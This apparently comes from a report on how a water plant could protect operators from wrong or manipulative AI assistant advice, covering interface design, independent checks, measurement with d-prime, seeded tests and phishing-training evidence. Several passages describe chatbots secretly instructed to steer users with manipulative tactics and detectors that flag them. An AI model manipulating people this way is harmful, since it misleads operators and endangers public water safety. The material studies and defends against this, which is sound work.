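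If the plant does want a first judgment from the operator, software can require it before showing the assistant's answer. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes hiding the language model's panel until an accountant has recorded an estimate, the evidence behind it and a confidence level. The proposal leaves open whether this would reduce harmful reliance or entrench a wrong first guess. The operator's entry has to be stored where the assistant can't read it. Otherwise the entry can act as a leading question, which the protocol tries to prevent, and the assistant can simply agree with it. Writing the entry takes about two minutes, which is reasonable for a short list of serious decisions but far too long for every alarm.

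### An instrument the assistant cannot influence

An independent measurement can show whether the assistant is right, regardless of its tone, arguments or aims. Forcing steps only make the operator think harder about information that may be wrong.

The closest published parallel is in medicine. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends that clinicians assess a patient themselves first and call a time-out when the AI's output conflicts with their bedside findings. This proposal has not been tested in a trial. Nobody appears to have measured how well an independent instrument protects people from an AI assistant that argues.

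Making a check available doesn't appear to be enough. In the AI Watchdog experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, the chatbot promoted a hotel that cost more and had a lower rating than the alternative. Both were real hotels with links to their Google listings, so participants could compare them. Half of the participants who received no warning chose the promoted hotel.

Effort is a likely reason. The same researchers cite five experiments, with a total of 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task alone. In the water plant's example log, the manual sample takes nine minutes. A second turbidity meter behind each filter would let operators check at a glance, but the plant would have to buy and calibrate the meters.

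How the meters are installed matters more than how many there are. The second meter needs its own sample line, because a blockage in a shared line would make both readings unreliable. It also needs its own display that the assistant cannot write to. The plant could also connect the meter to a simple automatic rule that takes a filter out of service when turbidity exceeds a set limit. An operator persuaded to keep the filter running would then have to override the shutdown instead of merely doing nothing. An automatic rule can cause problems too, such as shutting down healthy filters because of a faulty meter when the town is short of water.

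### A second person

In the flight simulator, pairs who watched the same automated aid made as many errors as people working alone. A second person may help more if they judge the case without seeing the aid's advice.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examined an arrangement of this kind. A person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. Otherwise, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides. The researchers calculated how such teams would have performed, without assembling any, by combining existing judgments from ten datasets. These contained over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people on matters such as skin cancer, faked videos and false headlines.

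The arrangement led to correct decisions 4.5 percentage points more often than giving people the AI's advice before they decided. A second person was needed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. The arrangement did better than advice with an explanation in 11 of 16 comparisons. It did worse in three, all from a task in which people working alone were barely better than chance, so the second person has to be competent.

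For a plant worried about wrong advice, though, the average matters less than the result when the AI was wrong. In those cases the arrangement did 12 points worse than ordinary advice, and it came out ahead overall only because it did 10 points better when the AI was right, which was 77% of the time. People who had reached a correct answer and then saw wrong advice kept their own answer 80% of the time. The second person rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time, because people judging alone tended to make the same mistakes as the AI. These AIs mostly gave a label or a probability, so people might keep their correct answers less often against an assistant that argues back.

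The water plant could keep the separate judgments but replace the vote with a rule that someone draws a sample whenever the operator, the colleague or the assistant thinks the filter may be failing. Suppose the operator and the colleague each miss one failing filter in five. If their mistakes were independent, they would both miss the same one only one time in 25. But they look at the same trends and will share some mistakes, so the rate will be higher, and it will be closer to one in five if the colleague has already heard the assistant's argument. The operator should therefore give the colleague the readings over the phone, but not the diagnosis.

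This takes two people a few minutes, and at night there may be only one person on site. Berger and colleagues found the largest gains when the second person was a strong performer, which is a reason to use an experienced operator on call rather than whoever is nearby.

### A plainer screen

Removing humanlike features takes none of the operator's time. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, suggest minimising typing indicators and word-by-word output, which add to the illusion of talking to a person. They also say that empathetic replies and social pleasantries lead users to overestimate a system's competence. The paper is a position paper and does not test the removal of any of these features.

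The experiments reported earlier give little reason to expect much from hiding the avatar. Hiding it also does not change the model, so if the vendor has trained the model to be warm and made it somewhat less accurate as a result, the plant would have to ask for a version without that training.

Removing every "I" could even do harm, because it would also remove expressions of doubt such as "I'm not sure whether this is the sensor". *Is That Clear?* (2026) notes that such expressions can reduce reliance on a language model's answers.

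Changing what the assistant is allowed to recommend looks more promising than changing how it talks. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* reports an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to someone in a mental health crisis. Without AI, their decisions were unbiased. When a biased AI recommended an action, both groups called the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the same kind of AI only flagged a feature of the case, without recommending an action, their decisions stayed unbiased.

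At the water plant, a flag might read "Turbidity after filter 4 has risen for 20 minutes", and a recommendation might read "Keep filter 4 in service". Flags leave more of the work to the operator, which takes time. They can also steer the decision. An assistant that flags last spring's sensor drift but omits this evening's rise in pressure across the filter favors keeping the filter in service.

An interface could also show users more information about the assistant. Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026), in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, showed people a chart of an AI's supposed values before they wrote essays with it. The share of text that came from the AI fell by an average of 20%. The essays had no right answer, so the study could not measure discernment, but a similar chart could remind operators on shift of the assistant's error rates,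 which they learn in class.

### Alerts during the conversation

All these changes are in place before the assistant answers, whereas an alert responds to the answer itself. The largest reported effect comes from a tool of this kind.

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 Americans ask a chatbot for advice on a topic such as managing money. The chatbot had secret instructions to steer them towards a harmful belief or choice, such as making risky investments, and could use 17 manipulative tactics. Each participant sent it seven to ten messages, and 238 of them used an interface called DISARM.

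After the chatbot's third reply, DISARM displayed a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative, followed by a short tutorial. From then on, a tag under each manipulative reply labelled the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Users who clicked on the reply saw the manipulative phrase highlighted, the name of the tactic, an explanation of how it might be working on them, and the hidden aim it served. A summary in the style of a nutrition label counted the tactics over the whole conversation.

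Participants rated how true they thought a statement was, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. Without DISARM, their beliefs moved an average of 15.3 points in the direction the chatbot wanted. With it, they moved 3.3 points, a reduction of 78%. Adjusted for topic, the difference was 12.1 points (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 16.3). Participants' trust in the chatbot's good intentions fell from 5.0 to 3.5 on a seven-point scale, but DISARM had a smaller effect on their intention to act on its advice. They went along with the chatbot in 40% of their messages and challenged its motives in fewer than 5%.

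A plant could not install this tool, because DISARM detected tactics by reading the chatbot's plan for each reply. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to write that plan by choosing a tactic and an aim, and an assistant under an attacker's control will not supply one. Smith and colleagues also tried to detect tactics from the text alone, but abandoned the attempt. Two of them labelled 100 replies and agreed with each other only moderately, and a language model given the same job agreed with them barely more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.01 to 0.11, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

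The study also had no harmless chatbot, so its results could reflect either discernment or blanket distrust. After the researchers revealed the deception, DISARM users' belief that AI assistants in general have users' interests at heart fell more than other participants' did, which suggests wider distrust. The researchers also did not test false alarms, which reading the chatbot's plan largely ruled out. At the water plant, a false alarm on a correct diagnosis of a failing filter could lead the operator to leave the filter in service. Repeated false alarms would add to alarm fatigue.

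AI Watchdog is closer to something a plant could use, because it reads only the conversation and runs separately from the chatbot. When it detects one of five manipulative patterns, a cartoon dog barks, names the suspected pattern and asks the user to reconsider. In five groups of 30 people, Poonsiriwong and colleagues compared such alerts with the advance briefings described earlier.

| Group | Followed the chatbot's steering |
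|---|---|
| No warning | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing an example | 59.3% |
| Alert at the moment, easy to dismiss | 53.7% |
| Alert at the moment, written reply required | 63.0% |

Only the dismissable alert differed significantly from no warning. In that group, 13% chose the worse hotel, compared with half of the unwarned group. The researchers had expected the compulsory reply to work best because it is a form of cognitive forcing, but it did not. They suggest that composing a reply may use up the attention people need to examine the message, though they did not measure attention. The software accepted a reply of any length, so people could also have typed a word or two just to get past this step.

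The differences between the four warned groups were small enough to be due to chance, so these figures don't show that a well-timed alert works better than a briefing, or that requiring a reply makes the alert less effective. A larger trial would have to compare the groups directly. It should also count how often alerts lead people to reject good suggestions, which this trial did not report.

False alarms were common in the group with dismissable alerts. The detector missed about one of the ten planned manipulations per person and raised an alert on about four of the 18 ordinary replies. Some of those replies may have been manipulative by accident, but human coders found this in only 2% of a sample. About two-thirds of the alerts were justified, because the chatbot manipulated people so often. If one in 100 of a plant assistant's answers were manipulative, the same error rates would mean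 that only about one alert in 27 was genuine. The other 26 would be a poor addition to a control room that already has many alarms.

The alerts also changed what people did without making them more aware of manipulation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues point out that a monitor that can do this is a second layer of persuasion, and they want it independently audited.

### Could design replace training?

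Unlike training, design changes do not depend on operators remembering a lesson. Training has so far reduced errors but not eliminated them, and Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues expect education to bring diminishing returns when the system encourages over-reliance. If the vendor could supply a less agreeable assistant, it would make little sense to spend two hours teaching operators to resist an agreeable one.

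Changes to the procedure and the screen can fail in three ways. Alerts can fail, as the detectors in both experiments did. Operators can skip procedures, and software that requires an entry can ensure only that they make one, not that they think about it. Tools also go down, so an operator who has always had a diagnosis on the screen will one day have to read the trends without it, possibly during the incident that disabled the assistant. Installing a second meter does not solve these problems if the operator does not know what its reading means.

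| Measure | Situation it addresses | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record a judgment first, out of the assistant's sight | Honest error, flattery | Less wrong advice followed, no overall gain; clinicians acted better with the AI's opinion first | About 2 minutes per decision |
| Check a separate instrument | Honest error, flattery, hidden aim | No direct trial; people often ignore a check they could make | About 9 minutes for a sample, seconds for a second meter |
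| Ask a second person who has not seen the advice | Honest error, flattery, hidden aim | More accurate overall, less accurate when the AI is wrong | A colleague's time, in 22% to 49% of cases |
| Remove names, avatars and typing effects | Flattery, at best | No consistent effect on trust | None for the operator |
| Show flags instead of recommendations | Honest error, biased advice | Kept decisions unbiased in one large experiment | Time to work out the action |
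| Alert the operator during the chat | Flattery, hidden aim | Strong effect when the tool could read the AI's plan, weaker with a real detector | Seconds per alert, most of them false if manipulation is rare |

None of these measures stops an impostor who pretends to be the shift supervisor on the phone, because the call does not go through the screen. Stopping the impostor still depends on an operator who knows the rule about calling back and is willing to apply it to a superior.

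No experiment has compared redesigning a control room with training its crew. AI Watchdog comes closest, comparing alerts with briefings, but it was too small to show whether either worked better. On present evidence, the separate meter is the first measure worth funding, because its reading stays true however persuasive the assistant becomes. The plant can also cheaply try private first judgments, and flags instead of recommendations, on the decisions in its list. Alerts can wait until someone shows that a detector works on honest assistants as well as dishonest ones.

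Training would then be narrower. Operators would spend less time learning to recognise manipulation and more time learning to use the meter, describe a problem to a colleague without revealing the assistant's diagnosis, and run the filters when the assistant is off.

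## Measuring whether operators resist

Once the water plant has trained its operators and installed a second meter, its managers could check whether these steps worked by asking operators how much they trust the assistant, quizzing them on how it fails, or counting how often they follow its advice. These measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same course. A plant that relies on the wrong one may pay for a course that only makes operators reject more advice, both good and bad.

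### What operators say and what they know

Trust questionnaires are the easiest measure to run. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) reproduces one that asks people to rate 12 statements, such as "I can trust the system", from 1 to 7. None of the statements concerns a particular piece of advice, so the ratings may not show whether an operator resists bad advice. An operator might rate the assistant highly because it is usually right and still catch its mistakes. A colleague might rate it poorly but follow it anyway because the shift is busy.

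Trust is somewhat related to behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on the AI also followed more of its recommendations, but their ratings explained only 18% of the variation. In an older experiment with an alarm aid, *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, people who trusted the aid more were more willing to accept its all-clear signals (a correlation of 0.31), but not more willing to act on its alarms.

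People's stated trust in a system is sometimes unrelated to how much they rely on it. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, people used the automation's advice more when it became more reliable and less when it became less reliable, but their trust ratings did not change. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) described AI as shallow, weak at mathematics and prone to hallucination, yet relied on it heavily. In the experiment with warning labels, the labels lowered trust in a sycophantic chatbot without reliably reducing its influence.

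*Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) gives no support for asking operators how well they understand AI instead of testing them. It combined three studies that compared people's ratings of their own AI literacy with their test scores, and found an average correlation of 0.055 (95% confidence interval −0.047 to 0.156). All three studies came from one research programme, so the figure may not hold elsewhere.

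A quiz measures what operators know, but that knowledge may not help them at the moment of decision. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) describe a work-sample test of AI skills for employers. They point out that someone can know that models hallucinate and still miss a hallucination in their own work when short of time. In the flood-barrier experiment, Yazan and colleagues found that people with higher AI-literacy scores were more likely to go along with the assistant. Tests that resemble the job look more useful. Verí cites a US Navy robotics course in which a realistic scenario revealed more about trainees' applied skill than generic AI-literacy tests did.

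### What operators decide

The share of advice that operators accept is closer to what matters in a plant, but a single overall figure can mislead. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, people agreed with the automated aid 71% of the time when it was wrong. Their overall agreement rate was 87%, the same as the aid's accuracy, so that figure alone would suggest that they relied on the aid the right amount.

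An operator can also agree with the assistant without being influenced by it. An operator who already suspects the sensor before the assistant says the same would have made the same decision alone. Researchers usually account for this by recording a first answer before showing the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies and describes two measures that use only the cases where the person and the AI initially disagree. They measure how often people who are wrong switch to right advice and how often people who are right resist wrong advice.

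In the datasets that Berger and colleagues combined, people usually resisted wrong advice but switched to right advice only 34% of the time. Rejecting right advice was the bigger problem, and measuring only over-reliance would have missed it.

However, asking for a first answer may change what people do, and many operators will go straight to the assistant. Zheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) had no first answers when they studied 315 conversations between students and ChatGPT in *Do Students Rely on AI?*, so they coded whether ChatGPT was correct, whether it addressed the question, whether the student followed it and whether the student's final answer was right. A plant could code its old control-room conversations the same way if it later learned what had caused each event.

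*Belief shift* is the change in someone's view after talking to the assistant. It can reveal an influence too weak to reverse a decision. For advice that is a number, researchers often calculate the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose an operator plans a coagulant dose of 30 milligrams per litre, the assistant recommends 40, and the operator settles on 38. The weight given to the advice is 8/10, or 0.8. This shows that the assistant strongly influenced the operator, but not whether 38 was a better dose than 30. The experiments on politics and on the flood barrier have the same limitation.

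Conversation makes resistance harder to measure. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues note that an assistant's influence can build up over many turns and that an answer may be partly right. They suggest inserting errors, tracking whether people verify answers, and following how reliance changes during a session. For written work such as handover notes, a plant could also measure how much of the assistant's wording operators reuse. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, measured this overlap with 47 people and found more of it when people had seen a complete AI answer. The answers contained no errors, so the overlap showed influence but not over-reliance.

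### What operators check

In the AutoCAMS experiments, researchers counted the readings that people opened before they acted. This measure is practical because it doesn't require anyone to give the operator wrong advice. A plant can record whether an operator took a sample during an ordinary shift, even when the assistant was right.

Research on automation also finds that people who check more follow wrong advice less often, according to *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*. But the same paper notes that people can open the right information and still make the error, as some AutoCAMS students did. Chat logs are even weaker evidence because, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes, they record what users write next but mostly leave out what users believe and later decide. They also miss checks made outside the chat, such as an operator going to the sampling tap.

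Operators can't check everything, so the plant should count checks only for its list of serious decisions. It should treat these checks as a sign of good habits and also measure whether the decisions were right.

### Telling right advice from wrong

Signal detection theory separately measures how well people tell two things apart and how readily they say yes. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who have to spot an AI's bad outputs, and Berger and colleagues apply it to advice.

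Suppose each recommendation gives the operator an impression of how sound it is. Right recommendations seem sounder on average, but some wrong ones seem sound too, so the two sets of impressions form overlapping bell curves. The operator follows every recommendation above some cut-off. Discernment, written *d′* ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves:

*d′* = *z*(share of right advice followed) − *z*(share of wrong advice followed)

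The function *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. It gives 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. An operator who follows right and wrong advice equally often has a *d′* of 0. A lecture that only raises the operator's cut-off for following advice lowers both shares but leaves *d′* unchanged.

In a hypothetical example, a water plant's AI assistant makes 200 recommendations, of which 180 are right and 20 are wrong. The plant tries two training courses on similar groups of operators.

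| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | *d′* | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 171 of 180 (95%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 1.4 | 21 |
| After course A | 162 of 180 (90%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 1.8 | 24 |
| After course B | 146 of 180 (81%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 1.4 | 40 |

Both courses halved over-reliance, so they would score the same in an evaluation that used only wrong advice. But course A improved discernment, while course B only made operators doubt more. To avoid 6 wrong recommendations, operators who took course B rejected about 25 more right ones than before, compared with 9 more for those who took course A.

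Subtracting one share from the other would overstate the benefit of course B. The gap between the two shares grew from 35 percentage points before training to 51 after course B, but raising the cut-off alone is enough to produce that increase, because the same change in the cut-off moves a share less when it is near 100%.

Total mistakes rose even after course A, because right recommendations outnumber wrong ones by nine to one. Course A still reduces total harm if following wrong advice is more than 1.5 times as harmful as rejecting right advice, and course B does if it is more than about 4 times as harmful. If sending cloudy water to a town is nine times as bad as idling a healthy filter, both courses are better than no training, though A is better than B. Making operators more doubtful can therefore be worthwhile, but a plant could probably do this more easily by telling them to be careful.

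Real people may be much worse than the operators in this example at telling right advice from wrong. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, participants followed an aid's advice on manoeuvres 75.3% of the time when it was right and 56.6% of the time when it was wrong, which gives a *d′* of about 0.5.

Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, found no evidence that the inoculation game *Bad News* made people better at telling true Indian headlines from fake ones. The proportion of true items may affect such results. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* cites evidence that the game raised people's ratings of true items when half the items were true, but not when most were false. A plant comparing two courses should therefore test both with the same proportion of wrong advice.

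The formula fails when an operator follows all or none of the advice, because *z* is then infinite. The usual fix, which Peh and colleagues recommend, is to add 0.5 to the number of recommendations followed and 1 to the number of tests. An operator who follows none of five wrong recommendations then gets a rate of 0.5/6, or about 8%, instead of zero. The formula also assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide, which a small test cannot confirm. Evaluators should always publish the two shares alongside *d′*.

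### How many tests are enough

Even with a good measure, a plant may run too few tests to tell whether training worked. Experiments are usually designed to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. By that standard, a plant needs about 42 independent tests in each group to show that training cut the rate of following wrong advice from 60% to 30%, and about 435 to show a fall from 10% to 5%. Improvement is therefore harder to show when operators already rarely follow wrong advice.

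Showing that course A is better than course B is also hard. They differ only in how often operators follow correct advice, 90% against 81%, and detecting that difference takes about 240 independent tests with correct advice in each group. A trial large enough to show a fall in over-reliance may be far too small to show an accompanying fall in how often operators follow correct advice.

A perfect score can also be misleading when there are few tests. If operators reject the wrong advice in all 30 tests, their true failure rate could still be nearly 10%, because a group with that rate would pass all 30 about one time in 20. If there are only five tests and they pass them all, the true rate could be as high as 45%.

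All these figures assume independent tests, but repeated tests of one operator are not independent, because someone who is easily persuaded in one test will probably be easily persuaded in the next. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of tests per person and *ρ* is the correlation between one person's results. If ten operators take ten tests each and *ρ* is 0.3, the 100 tests provide only as much information as about 27 independent ones.

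The simplest way to keep tests independent is to test each person once. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* did this by giving 150 people one wrong AI assessment each, which 25 of them accepted. The true acceptance rate is therefore roughly 12% to 23%. Most plants have fewer than 150 operators, so they will need either repeated tests or help from other plants.

### Measuring during live operations

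The plant can't rely only on counting what happens on shift, because operators may encounter too few wrong recommendations there to show whether they resist them. If the assistant makes 200 serious recommendations a year and 95% are right, only ten will be wrong, spread across all the plant's operators.

The plant may never find out which recommendations were wrong. An operator who takes a filter out of service, for example, removes the chance to see whether it would have failed. The plant learns least about the advice that operators accepted without checking, which is where over-reliance would be. A random audit can correct for this. Suppose operators accept 140 recommendations in a year without checking, and a technician promptly takes samples to check 28 of them, chosen at random. If 2 of the 28 turn out to be wrong, the best estimate for all 140 is 10. The estimate is rough because there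 are so few cases, but the plant would have no estimate without the audit.

Deliberately giving operators wrong advice would produce more cases, and operators would not know in advance which ones were tests. This matters because an operator who expects a trick will behave differently, for example by sampling everything that afternoon. But false advice in a running plant can be unsafe. An operator might act on it by telephone before anyone can explain that it was a test, or might be busy with it when a real fault begins.

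### Fictional threats at airports

Airport security has used seeded tests in live work for decades. Screeners seldom see a real bomb, and people are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. Many airports therefore use a seeded test called *threat image projection*. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) studied this method at one European airport.

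As passengers' bags go through the X-ray machine, the software adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to between 1% and 4% of the scans. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and immediately learns whether the software added the item. If it did, the screener examines the bag again without the added image. If not, staff search the bag or test it for explosives. The software records every hit and miss, and EU rules prescribe extra training for screeners whose scores fall below a threshold.

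Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these images, shown to 728 screeners over four years, and the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners whose projection scores were one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of detecting the items in covert tests. This is good evidence that the seeded tests measure a real skill.

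The scores overstated screeners' performance, though, because screeners found more of the projected items than of the real ones. This may be because some projected images look artificial. In an earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners judged about a third of such images unrealistic. Screeners may also have become familiar with the stored images, since only about a tenth of them changed each year. In the UK, QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)* describes reviewing the quality of airports' images for the aviation authority and the transport department.

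Buser and colleagues also could not get a usable count of false alarms from the system they studied, because screeners reject many bags for ordinary reasons such as too much liquid. Without that count, the researchers could calculate the share of threats found but not *d′*, so a screener who stopped every bag would have had a perfect score.

### What a plant could safely copy

A false diagnosis of a filter can set off a chain of real actions, whereas a fictional gun in a screener's image disappears at the press of a button, before anyone acts on it. The plant would also struggle to collect enough tests. Buser and colleagues found that distinguishing stronger from weaker screeners with modest reliability took about 100 images per screener. If an operator gets ten serious recommendations a week and 3% of them are seeded, the operator would see about 16 false ones a year and need more than six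 years to reach 100.

Replays are a safer way to use the idea. In a quiet period, the operator opens a separate screen with no connection to the controls and judges the assistant's advice on a past event. Some of the advice is wrong, and the operator learns immediately whether each judgment was correct. The replay closes as soon as a real alarm sounds. Operators know the event is past, so they may check more carefully than usual, but they don't know which advice is wrong. The plant can add a few surprise exercises in the full simulator, which would serve the same purpose as the airport's covert tests.

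The plant should never hide a real alarm to test whether operators notice that the assistant has left it out. It should also avoid seeding only false warnings, such as a recommendation to take a healthy filter out of service. Following these warnings does little damage, but operators would learn that the assistant's warnings are often false and might ignore one when a filter really is failing.

On live shifts, the plant can still run its random audits and record whether operators took samples and wrote down an initial judgment, all without giving them false advice.

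### Consent and blame

Operators who discover secret tests may stop trusting their managers as well as the assistant. Simulated phishing emails carry the same risk. The screeners in the study by Buser and colleagues knew that the projection system monitored them. A plant can likewise let operators know they will be tested by agreeing with them and their representatives what kinds of tests it will run, who will see the results and how long it will keep them. Only the timing and content of the tests need to stay secret.

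Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores, but this would be hard to justify at a plant. Buser and colleagues recommend a much higher standard of reliability when results have consequences for individuals. At their airport, meeting the strictest standard took between 357 and 728 images per screener in half a year. A plant might test each operator on only four pieces of wrong advice. Someone who follows wrong advice 30% of the time, like the trained operators in the example, would still have about a one in three chance of following at least two of the four, so disciplining operators on this evidence would often punish them for bad luck.

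A failed test may also reflect problems with the plant more than with the operator. If most operators follow the same wrong diagnosis, the assistant may be too insistent or the sampling tap too far away. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), warns that adding a human to an automated process does not guarantee better outcomes and should not be used to deflect accountability for the system's decisions. A plant that used test results mainly to blame its operators would be deflecting accountability in this way, and would give them a reason to hide real mistakes that it needs to know about.

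### No agreed test for persuasion

Researchers have not settled on a way to measure reliance, let alone resistance to persuasion. Raees and Papangelis found no consensus on measures across their 22 studies, 20 of which used participants without relevant expertise. Verí found no validated test of whether an individual can supervise an AI agent in all the necessary ways, from limiting its permissions to recovering from its errors.

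Resistance to persuasion is also hard to measure because the result depends on how good the persuader is. An operator who resists a clumsy script may give in to a more persuasive model. Peh and colleagues face a similar problem in their test of AI skills, where they have to prevent candidates from passing by copying the AI's answers. They argue for estimating how well copying works by trying the strongest low-effort strategy rather than the most obvious one, and for repeating the estimate whenever the model changes. Evaluators could apply both rules to a persuasion test by using the most convincing arguments they can produce and treating the results as expired when a stronger model arrives.

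The evaluator also has to separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of the advice. One way is to give operators both right and wrong advice, with and without supporting arguments. Suppose operators follow 90% of right advice and 20% of wrong advice without arguments, and 95% and 45% with them. Their *d′* falls from 2.1 to 1.8, which means the arguments made them worse at telling right advice from wrong, even though they also followed more of the right advice. If both percentages had risen without a change in *d′*, the arguments would have made operators more willing to follow advice in general without making them worse at judging it.

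### A minimum evaluation

An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine argues that the AI Act wrongly presumes human oversight will work, and that every high-risk use needs a test of whether people can use good advice and reject bad advice. The design below is a proposal for running such a test in a control room. Its numbers assume a correlation of 0.3 between results from the same operator.

| Part | Minimum requirement |
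|---|---|
| People | 40 working operators, with a random half taking the course before the test and the rest afterwards |
| Assistant | The version the plant uses, with the messages for each case fixed in advance |
| Cases | 16 per operator, none of them from the course: 12 with right advice and 4 with wrong advice, half of each kind plain and half argued |
| Setting | A simulator with other work to do, where checking takes as much effort as it does on shift |
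| Main results | The shares of right and wrong advice followed, with margins of error, and *d′* |
| Supporting results | Which independent readings operators obtained, and whether they kept to them when the assistant argued |
| Pass mark | Set before the test, from the harm each kind of mistake would do at the plant |
| Repeat | After any change of model, with new cases |

Using fixed messages matters because language models do not reliably make mistakes on request. When Peh and colleagues instructed a model to state a falsehood about a candidate's materials, it refused, and sometimes revealed the deception by explaining why. They now use code to insert errors after the model replies. Small changes to the materials can also alter a model's behaviour. Adding six facts to one task cut the rate of a typical fault from 9 in 10 to 4 in 10.

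The evaluator should record how long operators take but not reward speed, because an operator who accepts everything the AI suggests will finish fastest. Operators' trust scores and opinions of the course can go in an appendix.

With 20 operators in each group, the trial would have 80 tests with wrong advice per group, equivalent to about 42 independent tests. That is just enough to detect a fall from 60% to 30%. The result for right advice would be less precise, with a margin of about 11 percentage points either way on the difference between groups, so the trial could miss the 9-point loss that separates course B from course A. Detecting that loss would take about 86 operators per group, or somewhat fewer if everyone also took a test before the course. The comparison between plain and argued advice would be even less precise.

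Most plants do not have 40 operators, so a buyer would do better to require the trial from the vendor, which can recruit from many plants. A regulator could require vendors to use the same cases and publish the raw counts so others could combine the results. The buyer should also ask that someone other than the vendor write the wrong advice, since a vendor could make its course look effective by choosing errors that are easy to catch.

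## Keeping the effect on the job

Such a trial measures how well operators resist wrong advice that week, but not how well they will resist it on a night shift eight months later. Research on AI offers little help with this. Most tests of the AI lessons described earlier came within minutes of the lesson, and the longest delay was two days, in the French school workshop.

Phishing training is the best available comparison. Employers have long taught staff to resist deceptive emails, and researchers have measured the effects for months while staff were busy with their ordinary jobs, with mostly discouraging results.

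### What phishing training achieved at work

Much of this training is *embedded*, meaning that the employer sends its staff fake phishing emails and anyone who clicks on the link lands on a lesson. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, reports a 2023 test of this method on 19,789 employees at UC San Diego Health, who each received one fake email a month for eight months. The hospital system randomly assigned them to five groups. In one group, people who clicked saw only an error page. In the other four, they got a lesson, which was either a page to read or a set of questions, and either general or about the email they had just fallen for.

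On average, the click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower in the groups with lessons than in the group without. The choice of email mattered far more. 1.8% of recipients clicked on a fake notice about their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about vacation policy. By the eighth month, 56% of the staff had clicked at least once.

People closed the lesson page immediately in 37% to 51% of cases, depending on the version, and completed only 24% of the lessons. Those who had completed an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than those who had seen one without completing it. People who completed a page of reading showed no such reduction. Ho and colleagues take this contrast as a sign that the interactive lessons taught something, because if the difference only reflected how conscientious people were, those who finished should have done better in both formats.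 But completing an interactive lesson required answering every question, while completing the reading only required clicking a button at the bottom of the page, so the interactive format may have selected more strongly for conscientious people.

Making the lessons compulsory may not solve the problem. *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) studied a financial technology company that required its staff to take either a video course with a quiz or the same course with interactive exercises. About 89% completed it. Within three months, everyone received one fake email, and trained staff clicked on it about as often as untrained staff. But the untrained group had only 462 people, so the study cannot rule out a benefit of about 2 percentage points, roughly the benefit seen at the hospital.

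In the longest of the randomised experiments, training seems to have backfired. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months. Half saw a voluntary training page whenever they fell for a fake email, and this half went on to click more. In a later questionnaire, 43% of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe, which may partly explain the extra clicks.

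| Study | Employees | Training | Clicks with training | Clicks without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 19,789 | Voluntary lesson after each click, four versions | 1.7 points lower | (comparison group) |
| Rozema and Davis | 12,511 | Compulsory course, two versions | 10.5% | 9.8% |
| Lain and colleagues | Over 14,000 | Voluntary page after each failure | 3,593 in total | 3,087 in total |

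Ho and colleagues point out that some earlier workplace studies were more favourable, with staff clicking less over time. But those studies had no untrained group, so the later emails may have been easier to spot.

The small benefit at the hospital may not have come from the lessons' content. According to Ho and colleagues, a follow-up by Lain's team, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), found that training reduced clicking slightly, but no more than emails that only warned staff of consequences if they failed again. If reminders work as well as lessons, how often a plant reminds staff should matter more than how polished its lessons are.

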